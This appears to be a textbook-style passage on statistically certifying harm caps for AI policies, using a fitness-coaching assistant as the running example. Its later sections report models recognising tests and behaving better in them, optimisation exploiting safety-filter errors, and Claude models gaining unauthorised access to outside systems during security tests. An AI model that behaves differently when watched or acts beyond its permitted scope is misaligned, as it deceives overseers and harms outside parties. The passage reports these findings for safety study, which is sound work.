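Even with perfect labels, an audit measures harm only among the users it sampled. The methods described so far predict harm among future users by assuming that sampled and future users are independent draws from one population, or at least exchangeable. This assumption fails if the mix of users changes, the same people appear in the data many times, users affect one another, or the policy shapes the data the team uses to judge it.

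### A changed mix of users

Suppose 1,000 people try intensive mode before its launch. Among the 800 who are under 50, 16 report an injury (2%). Among the 200 who are older, 20 do (10%). The overall rate is 3.6%, below a cap of 5%. A health insurer then offers the assistant to its retired customers, and soon half of all users are over 50. If the risk at each age stays the same, the injury rate rises to 6%, above the cap, even though the policy is unchanged.

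This kind of change shows up in users' features, so a team can notice it before anyone is harmed. For example, the team can train a classifier to tell recent users from calibration users. If the classifier does better than chance on users it hasn't seen, the mix of users has changed.

The remedy is to reweight the calibration users by the density ratio

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) is the density of features x among calibration users and q(x) is their density among the new ones. Here the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for people under 50 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older people. The reweighted number of injuries is 16 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 = 60, which gives the correct rate of 6%. With many features, the classifier can supply the ratio. If the team trains it on equal numbers of old and new users, and it gives a user a probability s(x) of being new, the ratio is s(x)/(1 − s(x)). Reweighting costs some precision.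 The standard error here is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for 1,000 users drawn from the new population.

Jin and Egami suggest the same correction for conformal policy learning. The team multiplies each calibration user's existing weight by the density ratio and otherwise proceeds as in a trial with unequal propensities. If the team has to estimate the ratio, the guarantee becomes approximate.

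Reweighting can't correct for kinds of users missing from the calibration data, because there are no records of them to weight. It also fails if the relation between features and harm has changed. Let h_old(x) and h_new(x) be the injury rates among calibration users and new users with features x. Reweighting estimates the average of q(x)h_old(x), but the true rate is the average of q(x)h_new(x). Suppose many of the insurer's customers have heart conditions that the assistant doesn't record, and 15% of the new users over 50 get injured. The true rate is then 8.5%, while the reweighted estimate stays at 6%. A classifier that uses only age can't detect this problem. It shows up as a difference in injury rates between calibration users and new users of the same age, which appears only after some new users have been injured.

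Changes of this kind seem to be common. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) compares studies repeated at several sites and finds that differences in participants' recorded features don't fully explain why results differ between sites. It also finds that the unexplained change in outcomes was often smaller than the change in features, and that this pattern was stable enough to help predict results at a new site. A team could therefore treat a large change in features as a warning that the relation between features and harm may have changed too, although a small change doesn't prove that the relation has stayed the same.

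A more cautious approach is to ask how bad the result could be if both the users and their outcomes changed by a limited amount. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, estimate a policy's worst average outcome over all populations within a distance δ of the original one. They measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old. Their estimator uses cross-fitting and needs only a propensity model and two outcome models. For a yes-or-no event with an original rate p, the worst-case rate r is the solution above p of

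r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) = δ.

With an original rate of 3.6%, this gives:

| Permitted change δ | Worst-case injury rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.5% |
| 0.22 | 21% |

The shift in ages has a divergence of 0.22 but raised the rate only to 6%. The worst case is much higher because it assumes that the whole change raises the rate. Someone also has to choose δ, and the calibration data alone can't show how much the next population will differ. The calculation is probably most useful for finding the largest shift for which the policy is still guaranteed to meet the cap. For this policy and a 5% cap, that guarantee holds only if the population hardly changes.

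### Many records from one person

Suppose a team checks 10,000 conversations from 500 users, 20 from each. Conversations with the same person resemble one another, since a user with a weak knee has it in all 20. If ρ is the correlation between harm in two conversations with the same user, and m is the number of conversations per user, the variance of the estimated harm rate grows by the design effect,

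1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 10,000 conversations are equivalent to about 3,450 independent ones. If the harm rate per conversation is 1%, the one-sided upper 95% limit is about 1.28%, but a team that ignores the correlation will calculate 1.16% and may approve the policy under a 1.2% cap. More conversations with the same users add little, because the effective number approaches the number of users divided by ρ as m grows. For these 500 users, it can't exceed 5,000.

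The sign of clustering is that fewer people are harmed than would be expected by chance. If 1% of the conversations were harmful, independently of one another, about 91 of the 500 users would have at least one harmful conversation. With a correlation of 0.1, the number would be about 50 under a standard model of clustering.

The team should therefore treat the user as the unit of evidence. It should assign whole users to training or calibration data and compute the standard error from the per-user totals. Methods that rely on exact binomial counts, such as the umbrella algorithm, need one label per user, for example whether any of the user's conversations caused harm.

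Like the cap per message in the earlier example, a cap per conversation leaves open how many people come to harm, and heavy use widens the range. Suppose a cap allows harm in 1 conversation in 1,000, and each user has 1,000 conversations. A policy exactly at the cap then causes an average of one harmful conversation per user:

| How harmful conversations fall | Users harmed at least once |
|---|---|
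| A few users are harmed in every conversation | 0.1% |
| Every conversation has the same independent risk | 63% |
| Every user has exactly one, such as a bad first session | 100% |

If each conversation carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of harm, a user who has 1,000 conversations has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance of being harmed at least once. Keeping the share of such users harmed below 5% would require a cap of about 1 in 19,500 per conversation. A cap per user over a fixed period avoids having to convert between the two rates.

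### Users who affect one another

Conformal policy learning, like the estimates from logs, assumes that one user's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Suppose the coaching assistant serves running clubs whose members share a weekly distance target. When some members switch to intensive mode and run further, the others try to keep up.

Say that 4% of members get injured if nobody in their club uses the mode. Using it adds 2 percentage points to a member's own risk. Everyone's risk also rises with the share of clubmates who use it, by up to 4 points if all of them do. A trial can assign the mode to individual members or to whole clubs:

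| Trial design | Injured with intensive mode | Injured with ordinary answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the members of every club | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
| All members of half the clubs | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

Under a cap of 3 extra injuries per 100 users, the first trial would support giving the mode to everyone, but injuries would rise by 6 per 100 after the launch. The trial underestimates the increase because its comparison group is also affected, and because nobody in it experiences a club where everyone uses the mode.

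Interference also complicates the definition of harm, because each user's Y(1) and Y(0) now depend on what everyone else gets. The team has to compare whole policies, such as giving the mode to every club and giving it to none. It also has to count harm to people who don't get the intervention. If half of each club used the mode permanently, there would be 3 extra injuries per 100 members, and one of those 3 would happen to someone who never used it.

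A team can check for interference by comparing users who get ordinary answers across clubs where different shares of members use intensive mode. In this example, 4% of these users are injured in clubs where nobody uses the mode and 6% in clubs where half the members do. The comparison is reliable only if the team also sets these shares at random, since keen clubs might otherwise both adopt the mode and train harder.

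Randomising by club fixes the problem if most of the influence stays within clubs, but it needs more people. With ten members per club and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1.9, and 10,000 members provide as much information as about 5,260 independent users. If runners compare themselves on a city-wide leaderboard, the team has to randomise by city, and it may have only a few dozen cities.

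### When a policy shapes its own data

A policy that learns from its users affects what data it collects next. Suppose an assistant suggests interval training, which has a true injury rate of 10%, to one user. If that user is injured, the assistant never suggests intervals again. If not, it suggests them to one more user and then stops. Over many repetitions, the recorded injury rates average 14.5%, because when the first user is injured, the recorded rate stays at 100% with no second observation to lower it. Choosing the training plan with the lowest recorded rate pushes the error the other way, toward underestimating harm, because that plan's low rate is probably partly luck.

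Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) study this problem as feedback covariate shift in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. Each version of the policy depends on earlier observations and determines which actions appear in later ones, so the records are neither independent nor exchangeable. The signs in practice are that the mix of logged actions changes after every update and that harm forecasts based on older logs turn out wrong in the next round.

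A team usually can't know how its users will change, but it can compute exactly how its own policy has changed by comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to each action.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this property to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one. Their method needs a safe policy π0, whose true rate of adverse events is already below the cap, and a new policy π1 that someone has optimised for benefit. It mixes the two by limiting the ratio between their probabilities:

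πβ(a | x) ∝ min(π1(a | x), βπ0(a | x)).

The method caps each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new policy.

As an example, suppose the assistant recommends walking, jogging or intervals, with true injury rates of 1%, 4% and 20%.

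| Policy | Walking | Jogging | Intervals | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.7% |
| β = 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 4.4% |
| β = 2 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 5.7% |
| New policy | 20% | 30% | 50% | 11.4% |

The team doesn't know these injury rates, so it calibrates β on data from the safe policy:

1. Start with the smallest β and weight each calibration user by the ratio of πβ to π0 for the action that user got.
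2. Add an imaginary user who has an adverse event and the largest possible weight.
3. Compute the weighted event rate. If it is at or below the cap, move to a slightly larger β.
4. Stop at the first β that fails and use the one before it.

With 1,000 calibration users whose injuries match the true rates, and a cap of 5%, this procedure stops at a β of about 1.3. The resulting policy recommends intervals to 12% of users and has a true injury rate of 4.8%. The search has to start from the safe end because the event rate may not rise steadily with β. A search for the largest β with an acceptable estimate could skip over a dangerous range and settle on a value whose estimate was acceptable only by chance.

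To apply the limit, the assistant can use rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ0/π1), and otherwise draws again. With β = 1.3, it always accepts walking and jogging but accepts intervals only 13% of the time, so it needs about 1.8 draws per recommendation. This also works when the action is a long piece of text and the alternatives are too many to list. The team can change the cap without retraining either model.

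The guarantee depends on how stable the calibration is. If events are coded as 0 or 1 and the cap is below one half, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected event rate is at most

α + (1 − α)ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another. With a cap of 5% and an ε of 0.01, the bound is almost 6%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute after several rounds of updates, so the practical version treats all past policies as one average policy.

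Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. One tests a related method that sets a threshold on a fixed system's output, so the results are not direct evidence about policy control. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and the method removed claims with low confidence scores. Across targets from 0.5% to 10%, the method kept the average share of false claims at or below the target. It also retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives, including Learn then Test.

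In another experiment, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in data on robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records and picked ten more, while an artificial rule made unusual records likely to be off limits. Policy control held violations to the target of 20% while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without any control.

The third experiment came closest to a policy that repeatedly retrains on its own data. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates protein design. Without control, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. The method limited this share, and with targets above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. These results support the method's basic logic, but the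 targets are far looser than any reasonable harm cap, and a mistake could not have hurt a real user in any of the experiments.

### A guarantee for the policy actually released

The guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control* is an average over calibration samples, so it has the same weakness as the guarantee in conformal policy learning. Guo and colleagues instead aim for a failure probability of at most η at each update, and they change both the weights and the safety margin.

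Ordinary weights compare the new policy with the policy that produced each record, but don't account for how earlier records influenced later policies. Guo and colleagues treat the records as an unordered collection and add an imaginary record with the worst possible outcome. They then ask how likely each record is to be the latest one, given the sequence of policies. An exact answer requires summing over every possible order, and even 20 records have more than 2 × 10^18 possible orders.

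The shortcut uses a table with a row for each policy and a column for each record. Each cell contains the probability that the policy would take the recorded action. The algorithm rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row and column adds up to 1, and the last row gives the weights. In a test on breast-cancer data, the shortcut put the rate of missed cancers at 2.6% with 70 records and 2.5% with 80. The exact calculation for the same sequence of policies gave 2.4% and 2.3%.

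The safety margin has to cover every candidate policy at once, because the team will pick one after seeing the estimates. Let p_i(λ) be the weight of record i for candidate λ, L_i its outcome (1 for an adverse event), and R(λ) the weighted event rate. The margin comes from a bootstrap, a way of estimating sampling error by simulation:

1. Compute each record's contribution to the error, p_i(λ)(L_i − R(λ)), for every candidate.
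2. Draw a random number from a standard bell curve for each record, multiply the record's contributions by it, and add them up separately for each candidate.
3. Keep the largest of these sums.
4. Repeat many times, and take as the margin the value that a share η of the results exceed.
5. Approve the candidates for which R(λ) plus the margin is at most α. If there are none, use the known safe policy.

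With a single candidate and equal weights, the margin at η = 0.05 is the usual 1.645 standard errors. With many similar candidates, the margin grows only a little, because the same random numbers apply to all of them and their errors rise and fall together. Dividing η by the number of candidates does not account for this correlation.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and saved 11 versions during training. For each version, a second model scored the proposed answers, and the system declined to answer if the score fell below a threshold. The cap allowed errors in at most 10% of the answered questions, with η = 0.2. In 200 repetitions, the method met the cap at least 80% of the time for every version.

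By comparison, Learn then Test, which assumes independent draws, stayed within the cap when calibration began with 512 or 1,024 answers from the original model. When it began with 4,096, the error rate exceeded 10% for some later versions, because the extra data reduced statistical uncertainty about a model that was no longer in use.

On medical claims, where nothing shifted, both methods met their targets with the required probability over 1,000 random splits of the data. Learn then Test was much more cautious. The method from *Conformal Policy Control* retained more claims but did not reliably meet the target in individual splits.

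The SafetyBench test contained no feedback, because Guo and colleagues saved the 11 versions in advance and the calibration results never affected training. Their simulations of cancer diagnosis and stock picking did include feedback. The success rates apply to each version separately. If failures were independent, a 20% chance of failure for each of the 11 versions would mean a 91% chance of at least one failure.

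The theory behind the method has several demanding assumptions:

- Users arrive as independent draws from a population that doesn't change, and the risk of each action for a given kind of user stays the same.
- The team chooses from a fixed, finite set of candidates.
- It has a fallback policy that it knows to be safe.
- Every policy gives every action at least some minimum probability.
- The policies eventually settle down instead of continuing to change sharply.
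- The sample is large, since the guarantee holds only in the limit.

Guo and colleagues warn that the result is not an unconditional guarantee for finite samples. For a coaching assistant, the weakest assumption may be that users are independent draws from one population. If people who get injured delete the app, the policy also changes who is left. The remaining users are hardier, so the injury rate falls even though the advice is no safer.

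### Monitoring after release

A certificate issued before launch can't rule out later changes, so the team needs to keep measuring. The most useful tool is a randomised holdout, a small group of eligible users who stay on the baseline. If injuries rise every January because people take up exercise, they rise in the holdout too, and the difference between the groups still shows what intensive mode adds. With 100,000 users, 5% of them in the holdout, and an injury rate of 5%, the team can estimate that difference to within about 0.6 percentage points. The team has to assign new users to the holdout at random as they join, or it will stop resembling the rest. If users affect one another, the team should assign whole clubs to the holdout instead of individuals. Users in the holdout miss out on any benefit of intensive mode.

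Teams will want to look at these figures every week, and ordinary confidence limits don't allow for that. Testing a growing data set ten times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm becomes certain. A monitoring rule can avoid this by keeping a score that works like the winnings from a bet against the policy. The score starts at 1 and changes as each user's follow-up window ends. For a cap of 5% and a suspected rate of 8%, it is multiplied by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 after an injury and by 0.92/0.95 ≈ 0.968 otherwise. If the true rate is 5% or less, the score doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks.

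If the true rate is 8%, the score reaches 20 after about 370 users on average. At 6% it tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound. Averaging several scores with different suspected rates makes the rule more sensitive while keeping the same limit on false alarms. That limit holds as long as each new user's risk, given everything that happened before, is at or below the cap, even if users aren't independent or the policy learns from earlier users.

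The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a policy is safe. To look for evidence of safety, the team can run a second score based on an assumed rate of 3%, multiplying it by 0.6 after an injury and by 0.97/0.95 ≈ 1.021 otherwise. If this score reaches 20, the team has good evidence that the rate was below the cap at least some of the time. At a true rate of 3%, this takes about 610 users.

Both scores can be updated only after outcomes are observed. Prinster and colleagues recommend conformal martingales to detect a changed population sooner. These scores are calculated from bets on users' ranks instead of on injuries. If new users are exchangeable with the calibration users, ranking them by a measure such as age or predicted risk should put each new user at a random position among the calibration users. The score grows if new users repeatedly rank near one end.

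The team should write down before launch what each signal will trigger. For the coaching assistant, the rules might be:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The injury score reaches 20 | Stop offering intensive mode and move current users to ordinary answers |
| The score for a changed population reaches 20 | Stop offering the mode to the new kinds of users and recalibrate |
| A hospital admission that may be linked to the mode | Pause new offers until a clinician has reviewed the case |
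| Replies to the follow-up survey fall below an agreed share | Pause new offers until the team has reached the missing users |

The speed of the launch matters as much as the alarm. If 100 people a day start intensive mode and follow-up takes 90 days, about 9,000 people are partway through at any time. At a true injury rate of 8%, about 720 of them will be injured unless the team intervenes, compared with 450 if the rate were at the cap. Starting with ten people a day would cut the number exposed to 900, though evidence for the alarm would accumulate more slowly. Weekly checks for early signs, such as reported pain, can shorten the delay.

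Every model update needs a new approval decision. Reweighting old data is reasonable if the update only changes how often the assistant chooses each mode. If the update replaces the model behind the modes, they become new interventions, so the new model should start with a small random share of users, alongside the current version and the holdout, and be approved separately.

The team should divide the failure probability among these approvals, as it would among repeated tests of one policy. With 12 updates a year and a total of 5%, each approval gets about 0.4%. To pass a 5% cap, a trial with no adverse events then needs at least 107 users, up from 59. If the number of updates is unknown, the team can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the allowance for each later update. A company that rents its model from another firm should also lock the version it uses,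 because it won't test an update it doesn't know about.

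## What a satisfied cap does not guarantee for a learned policy

Even if the coaching assistant's labels are accurate, its mix of users is stable, and its true harm rate is below the cap, the policy can still be dangerous for some people, and the harm it does can be severe. Training the policy to score well on a measure of harm may also make a low score weaker evidence that it is safe.

### High risk for a few people

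If 5% of users face a 15% chance of harm and the rest face 0.2%, the overall rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.94%. The policy meets a 1% cap, but about 80% of the harm falls on that 5% of users. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee has this limitation because it averages over users.

A team can apply the cap to each group separately. With a 1% cap and a failure probability η of 5%, it needs at least 299 users from each group, none of them harmed. A random sample would need about 6,000 people to include 299 from the vulnerable 5%. If the team launches only when every group passes, it can use the full η for each test, because a policy that is too dangerous for one group would still have to pass that group's own test. If it instead offers the mode to whichever groups pass, it has to divide η among the tests for all the groups. Dividing η equally among 20 groups raises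 the minimum to 597 users per group.

The larger problem with separate caps for each group is that a safe policy has more chances to fail. A group with a true harm rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of showing no harm among 299 users, but the chance that 20 such groups all show none is about 1 in 160,000. With 1,500 users per group, the team can accept up to eight harmed users in each, and the chance that all 20 groups pass rises to about 93%. That takes 30,000 users, while 1,500 would be plenty for a single overall cap.

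Showing that a group's risk is high takes far fewer people than showing that it is low. Among 30 users with a 15% risk, there is an 85% chance that at least three come to harm. If the risk were 1%, this would happen in about 1 sample in 300. A team with too little data to set caps by group can therefore still check the groups it worries about most.

Smaller groups protect people better, but ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 groups, and with continuous features hardly any two users are alike. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) considers this extreme for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a person's outcome with a stated probability. If a method guarantees that probability at every feature value, whatever the population, its intervals have infinite average length and are useless. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage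 control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for conditional means, which are closer to the problem here because the harm rate among users with features x is a conditional mean.

Suppose a team tests a policy on 10,000 users and finds no harm. The policy could still harm every user with some rare combination of features. If 1 in 100,000 users had that combination, a sample of this size would include none of them about 90% of the time. A larger sample shrinks the group that could go unnoticed, but never to zero. To protect users with every feature value, the team has to add an assumption, such as that risk changes gradually with age.

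Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, propose a compromise called average conditional risk. It applies the idea of interventionist harm to a change of policy, measuring the share of people whose group does worse on average under the new policy than under the existing one. In their example, one policy raises outcomes by 4 points for half the population and lowers them by 2 for the other half, while another raises them by 1 point for everyone. Both raise the average by 1 point, but the average conditional risk is 50% for the first and zero for the second. If intensive mode made the vulnerable 5% of users worse off on average, its average conditional risk would be 5%, which would exceed a 1% limit.

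Since the true group effects are unknown, Jia and colleagues use a Bayesian model to calculate r(x), the probability that a change makes people with features x worse off on average. They then maximise the expected gain while keeping the average of r(x) over everyone affected below a limit, which is a Neyman-Pearson problem. In one of their illustrations, the estimated gain is 10 points for one group, with a standard deviation of 10, and 1 point for another, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The chance of a loss is 16% in the first group and under 0.1% in the second. If the groups are equal in size and the limit is 5%, the policy changes the decision only for the second group, although its expected gain is a tenth as large.

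More data helps with this measure, because r(x) shrinks wherever the true effect is positive. But the calculation can also depend heavily on the model. Jia and colleagues applied it to a scoring system that the US military used to rate the security of regions during the Vietnam War. The system always gave the same score to regions with the same data, so there was no overlap, and the model had to extrapolate to estimate the outcomes under other scores.

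### Scale and severity

Among a billion users, a cap of 1 in 10,000 permits harm to 100,000 people, and more if the cap resets every month. A designer who wants to limit the number of people harmed to K has to set the cap at K/N, where N is the number of users. A limit of 1,000 people allows a rate of 1% with 100,000 users, but only one in a million with a billion users.

This limit, K, also determines how fast a staged launch can grow. If none of the first n users is harmed, the upper 95% confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. The next stage can then have up to K/3 times as many users, before any allowance for repeated tests. With a limit of 1,000 people, the next stage can be 333 times as large. If the harm is death and the limit is ten people, each stage can be only about three times as large as the last.

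Counting people also leaves out how badly the policy hurts them. In the next table, a 1-point loss stands for a week of soreness and a 1,000-point loss for a permanent disability.

| Policy | Losses | Harm rate | Expected loss per user | Average loss among the worst-off 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% of users lose 1 point | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0.99% lose 1 point and 0.01% lose 1,000 | 1% | 0.11 | 1,000 |
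| C | 11% lose 1 point | 11% | 0.11 | 1 |

A 1% cap on the harm rate allows both A and B. A cap of 0.05 on expected loss rules out B, but no cap on expected loss can tell B from C. A cap on the average loss among the worst-off users can. For a loss L and a worst-off share q, this average is the smallest value, over all t, of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/q.

The earlier ranking method works for both alternatives. For a cap on expected loss, b(x) becomes the expected loss in each group. For a cap κ on the worst-off average, the designer fixes t, uses the expected amount by which loss exceeds t as b(x), and sets the budget at q(κ − t). The designer solves this ranking problem for each t, and the best of these solutions is the optimal policy.

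Even a better constraint has to be checked against evidence, and in a trial of 10,000 users, the worst-off 0.01% is one person. For extreme losses, the team probably needs both a limit on what the assistant can do, such as a maximum weekly increase in running distance, and medical evidence that damage within that limit is rarely permanent.

### Training against a harm measure

Developers can also build a limit on harm into a language model's training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a cost model that learns from people's judgments about which response is more harmful, and maximises average reward subject to a limit on average cost. Safe RLHF enforces the limit through a penalty on cost that it keeps adjusting during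 training, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains.

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test with a chosen failure probability:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the model to maximise reward while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below the limit. The margin makes the model more likely to pass the final test.
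3. Generate responses to the held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence limit on their average cost. Release the model only if this is within the limit. Otherwise, return no model.

The experiments used three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest, at a permitted failure probability of 10%, the trained model met the limit on a large held-out set every time. This puts the failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence, which only just supports the claimed 10% limit on failures. In another experiment, with one run for each of five cost limits, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

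The main weakness is that the final test scores harm with the same cost model that guided training, so the labels are not independent even though the prompts are new. If the model has learned to write harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, it will pass the test.

Limiting the average cost score is also not the same as limiting the harm rate, because nine responses with a score of −1 can offset one with a score of +9. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on differences between responses. Adding 5 to every score would leave the fit to the training data unchanged, so the data don't determine what a limit of zero means. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to separate harmful from harmless scores, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. A later method, RAD, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises, constrains the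 whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That addresses the offsetting, but RAD still needs a cost measure that tracks real harm.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how optimisation can magnify a small error in a harm measure. They study a system that generates N responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts an unsafe response that the model generates with probability ε, and the reward model scores it above every safe response. The system then returns it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this probability is 0.1% for one response and about 95% for 3,000, although the filter's average accuracy is the same in both cases.

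In their main experiment, Wachi and colleagues generated 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and used a separate classifier to judge which were unsafe. As the number of candidates per prompt rose from 1 to 256, the share of unsafe responses among those returned rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The candidates and the filter were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the candidates. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce harm, and a developer can't predict which from the filter's error rate.

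Limiting how far the system departs from its original behaviour limits the damage. If no accepted response becomes more than three times as likely as before, for example, the unsafe share can't more than triple. Wachi and colleagues tested a related limit, which kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level with the first reward model. With the second, the unsafe share was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% under unrestricted selection. Such limits can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has accepted.

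These results come from selecting among finished responses, not from training. Training might magnify errors more because it repeatedly steers a model towards high scores, but Wachi and colleagues don't measure this.

The best defence is a final test that uses new data and a new source of harm labels. The coaching team would give the finished policy to new users and count their injuries three months later. Scoring more responses with the old cost model would not help.

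If the team retrains the policy in response to an independent test, the next test will need fresh data. New human raters may share the blind spots of the people who trained the cost model, in which case a policy that has learned to exploit those blind spots will still pass. Measuring real outcomes avoids this problem but can miss harm that nobody thought to record.

### Behaviour in tests and after release

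Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a measured harm rate can be too low. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases and does no harm in them, but does harm in 2% of all other cases, including those in real use. The measured rate will be about 0.4%, and the policy will appear to meet a 1% cap. A larger test of the same kind would have the same bias. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

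A test's actual conditions can also differ from the intended ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take more risks than it would with real users, so these cases don't give a harm rate for ordinary use.

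Anthropic's searches for incidents illustrate how hard it is to count harm. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

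Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 10% to 36%. The tests set a difficult hacking task and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models, so the rate doesn't carry over to other uses.

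Outside review can help, but its value depends on the reviewers' access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They could not confirm that alignment training or safeguards made the models safe, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither.

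The remedy for common and reversible harms is a staged launch with a randomised holdout. When the harm would be catastrophic, nobody can wait for the outcomes, so the launch has to be justified by other evidence, such as the model's capabilities, what its access controls prevent, and whether monitoring catches failures planted by testers.

Users may also change their behavior after release. Once people learn that reporting an old injury excludes them from intensive mode, some will stop reporting it. In the earlier example with 1,000 users and a 5% cap, the best policy harmed 50 people and kept all 200 users with a past injury on ordinary answers. If half of those 200 hide their injury and get intensive mode, about 30 more people are harmed, and the rate rises to about 8%. The team can't detect this from data on users who had no reason to lie. It could instead ask testers to try to get around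 the exclusion, and check what users report against their recorded activity.

### Harmful outputs and harmed users

Another approach is to calculate how likely a model is to produce a harmful answer to one prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of bounding this probability. The simpler one generates many answers, counts the harmful ones and computes an exact binomial interval. If none are harmful, the interval's lower limit is zero.

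The new method searches for harmful answers in a tree of possible answers that branches at each token. It favours branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful answers. The summed probabilities of the harmful answers it finds are a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer. This bound is valid even if the search is poor, because any harmful answers it missed could only have raised the sum.

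Nazeri and colleagues tested three small models on requests such as how to rob a bank, allowing each method 1,000 tokens. Sampling found no harmful answers, but 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 11 to 95 answers, so its upper limits on the probability of a harmful answer ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The new method's lower bounds were at most about 1.3 in a million. In one setting, the true probability for the bank-robbery prompt could be anywhere from 1.3 in a million to 10%.

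A lower bound can prove that a model breaks a strict cap, but not that it meets one. More samples would lower the upper limit for a given prompt. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,000 answers, none of them harmful, and the result would apply only to that prompt.

Both bounds also depend on the definition of a harmful answer. Several of the experiments used a short list of forbidden words. One list included Scapy, a general-purpose tool for handling network traffic, so an answer that named it could count as harmful even if it warned the user not to break the law.

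A harmful output is also different from harm to a person. Suppose 1,000 users each send a dangerous request. The model gives 1% of them, or ten people, a harmful answer, and one of the ten uses it to hurt someone. If that person would have found the same instructions elsewhere, the model caused no harm relative to the baseline. Conversely, a coaching plan can injure someone over three months even though every message in it looks harmless.

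A cap on harm among users does not cover harm to outsiders. It would count none of the people and organisations affected by the UK tests, who had not asked Claude for anything. Covering them requires a separate limit on harm to outsiders and a way for outsiders to report it.
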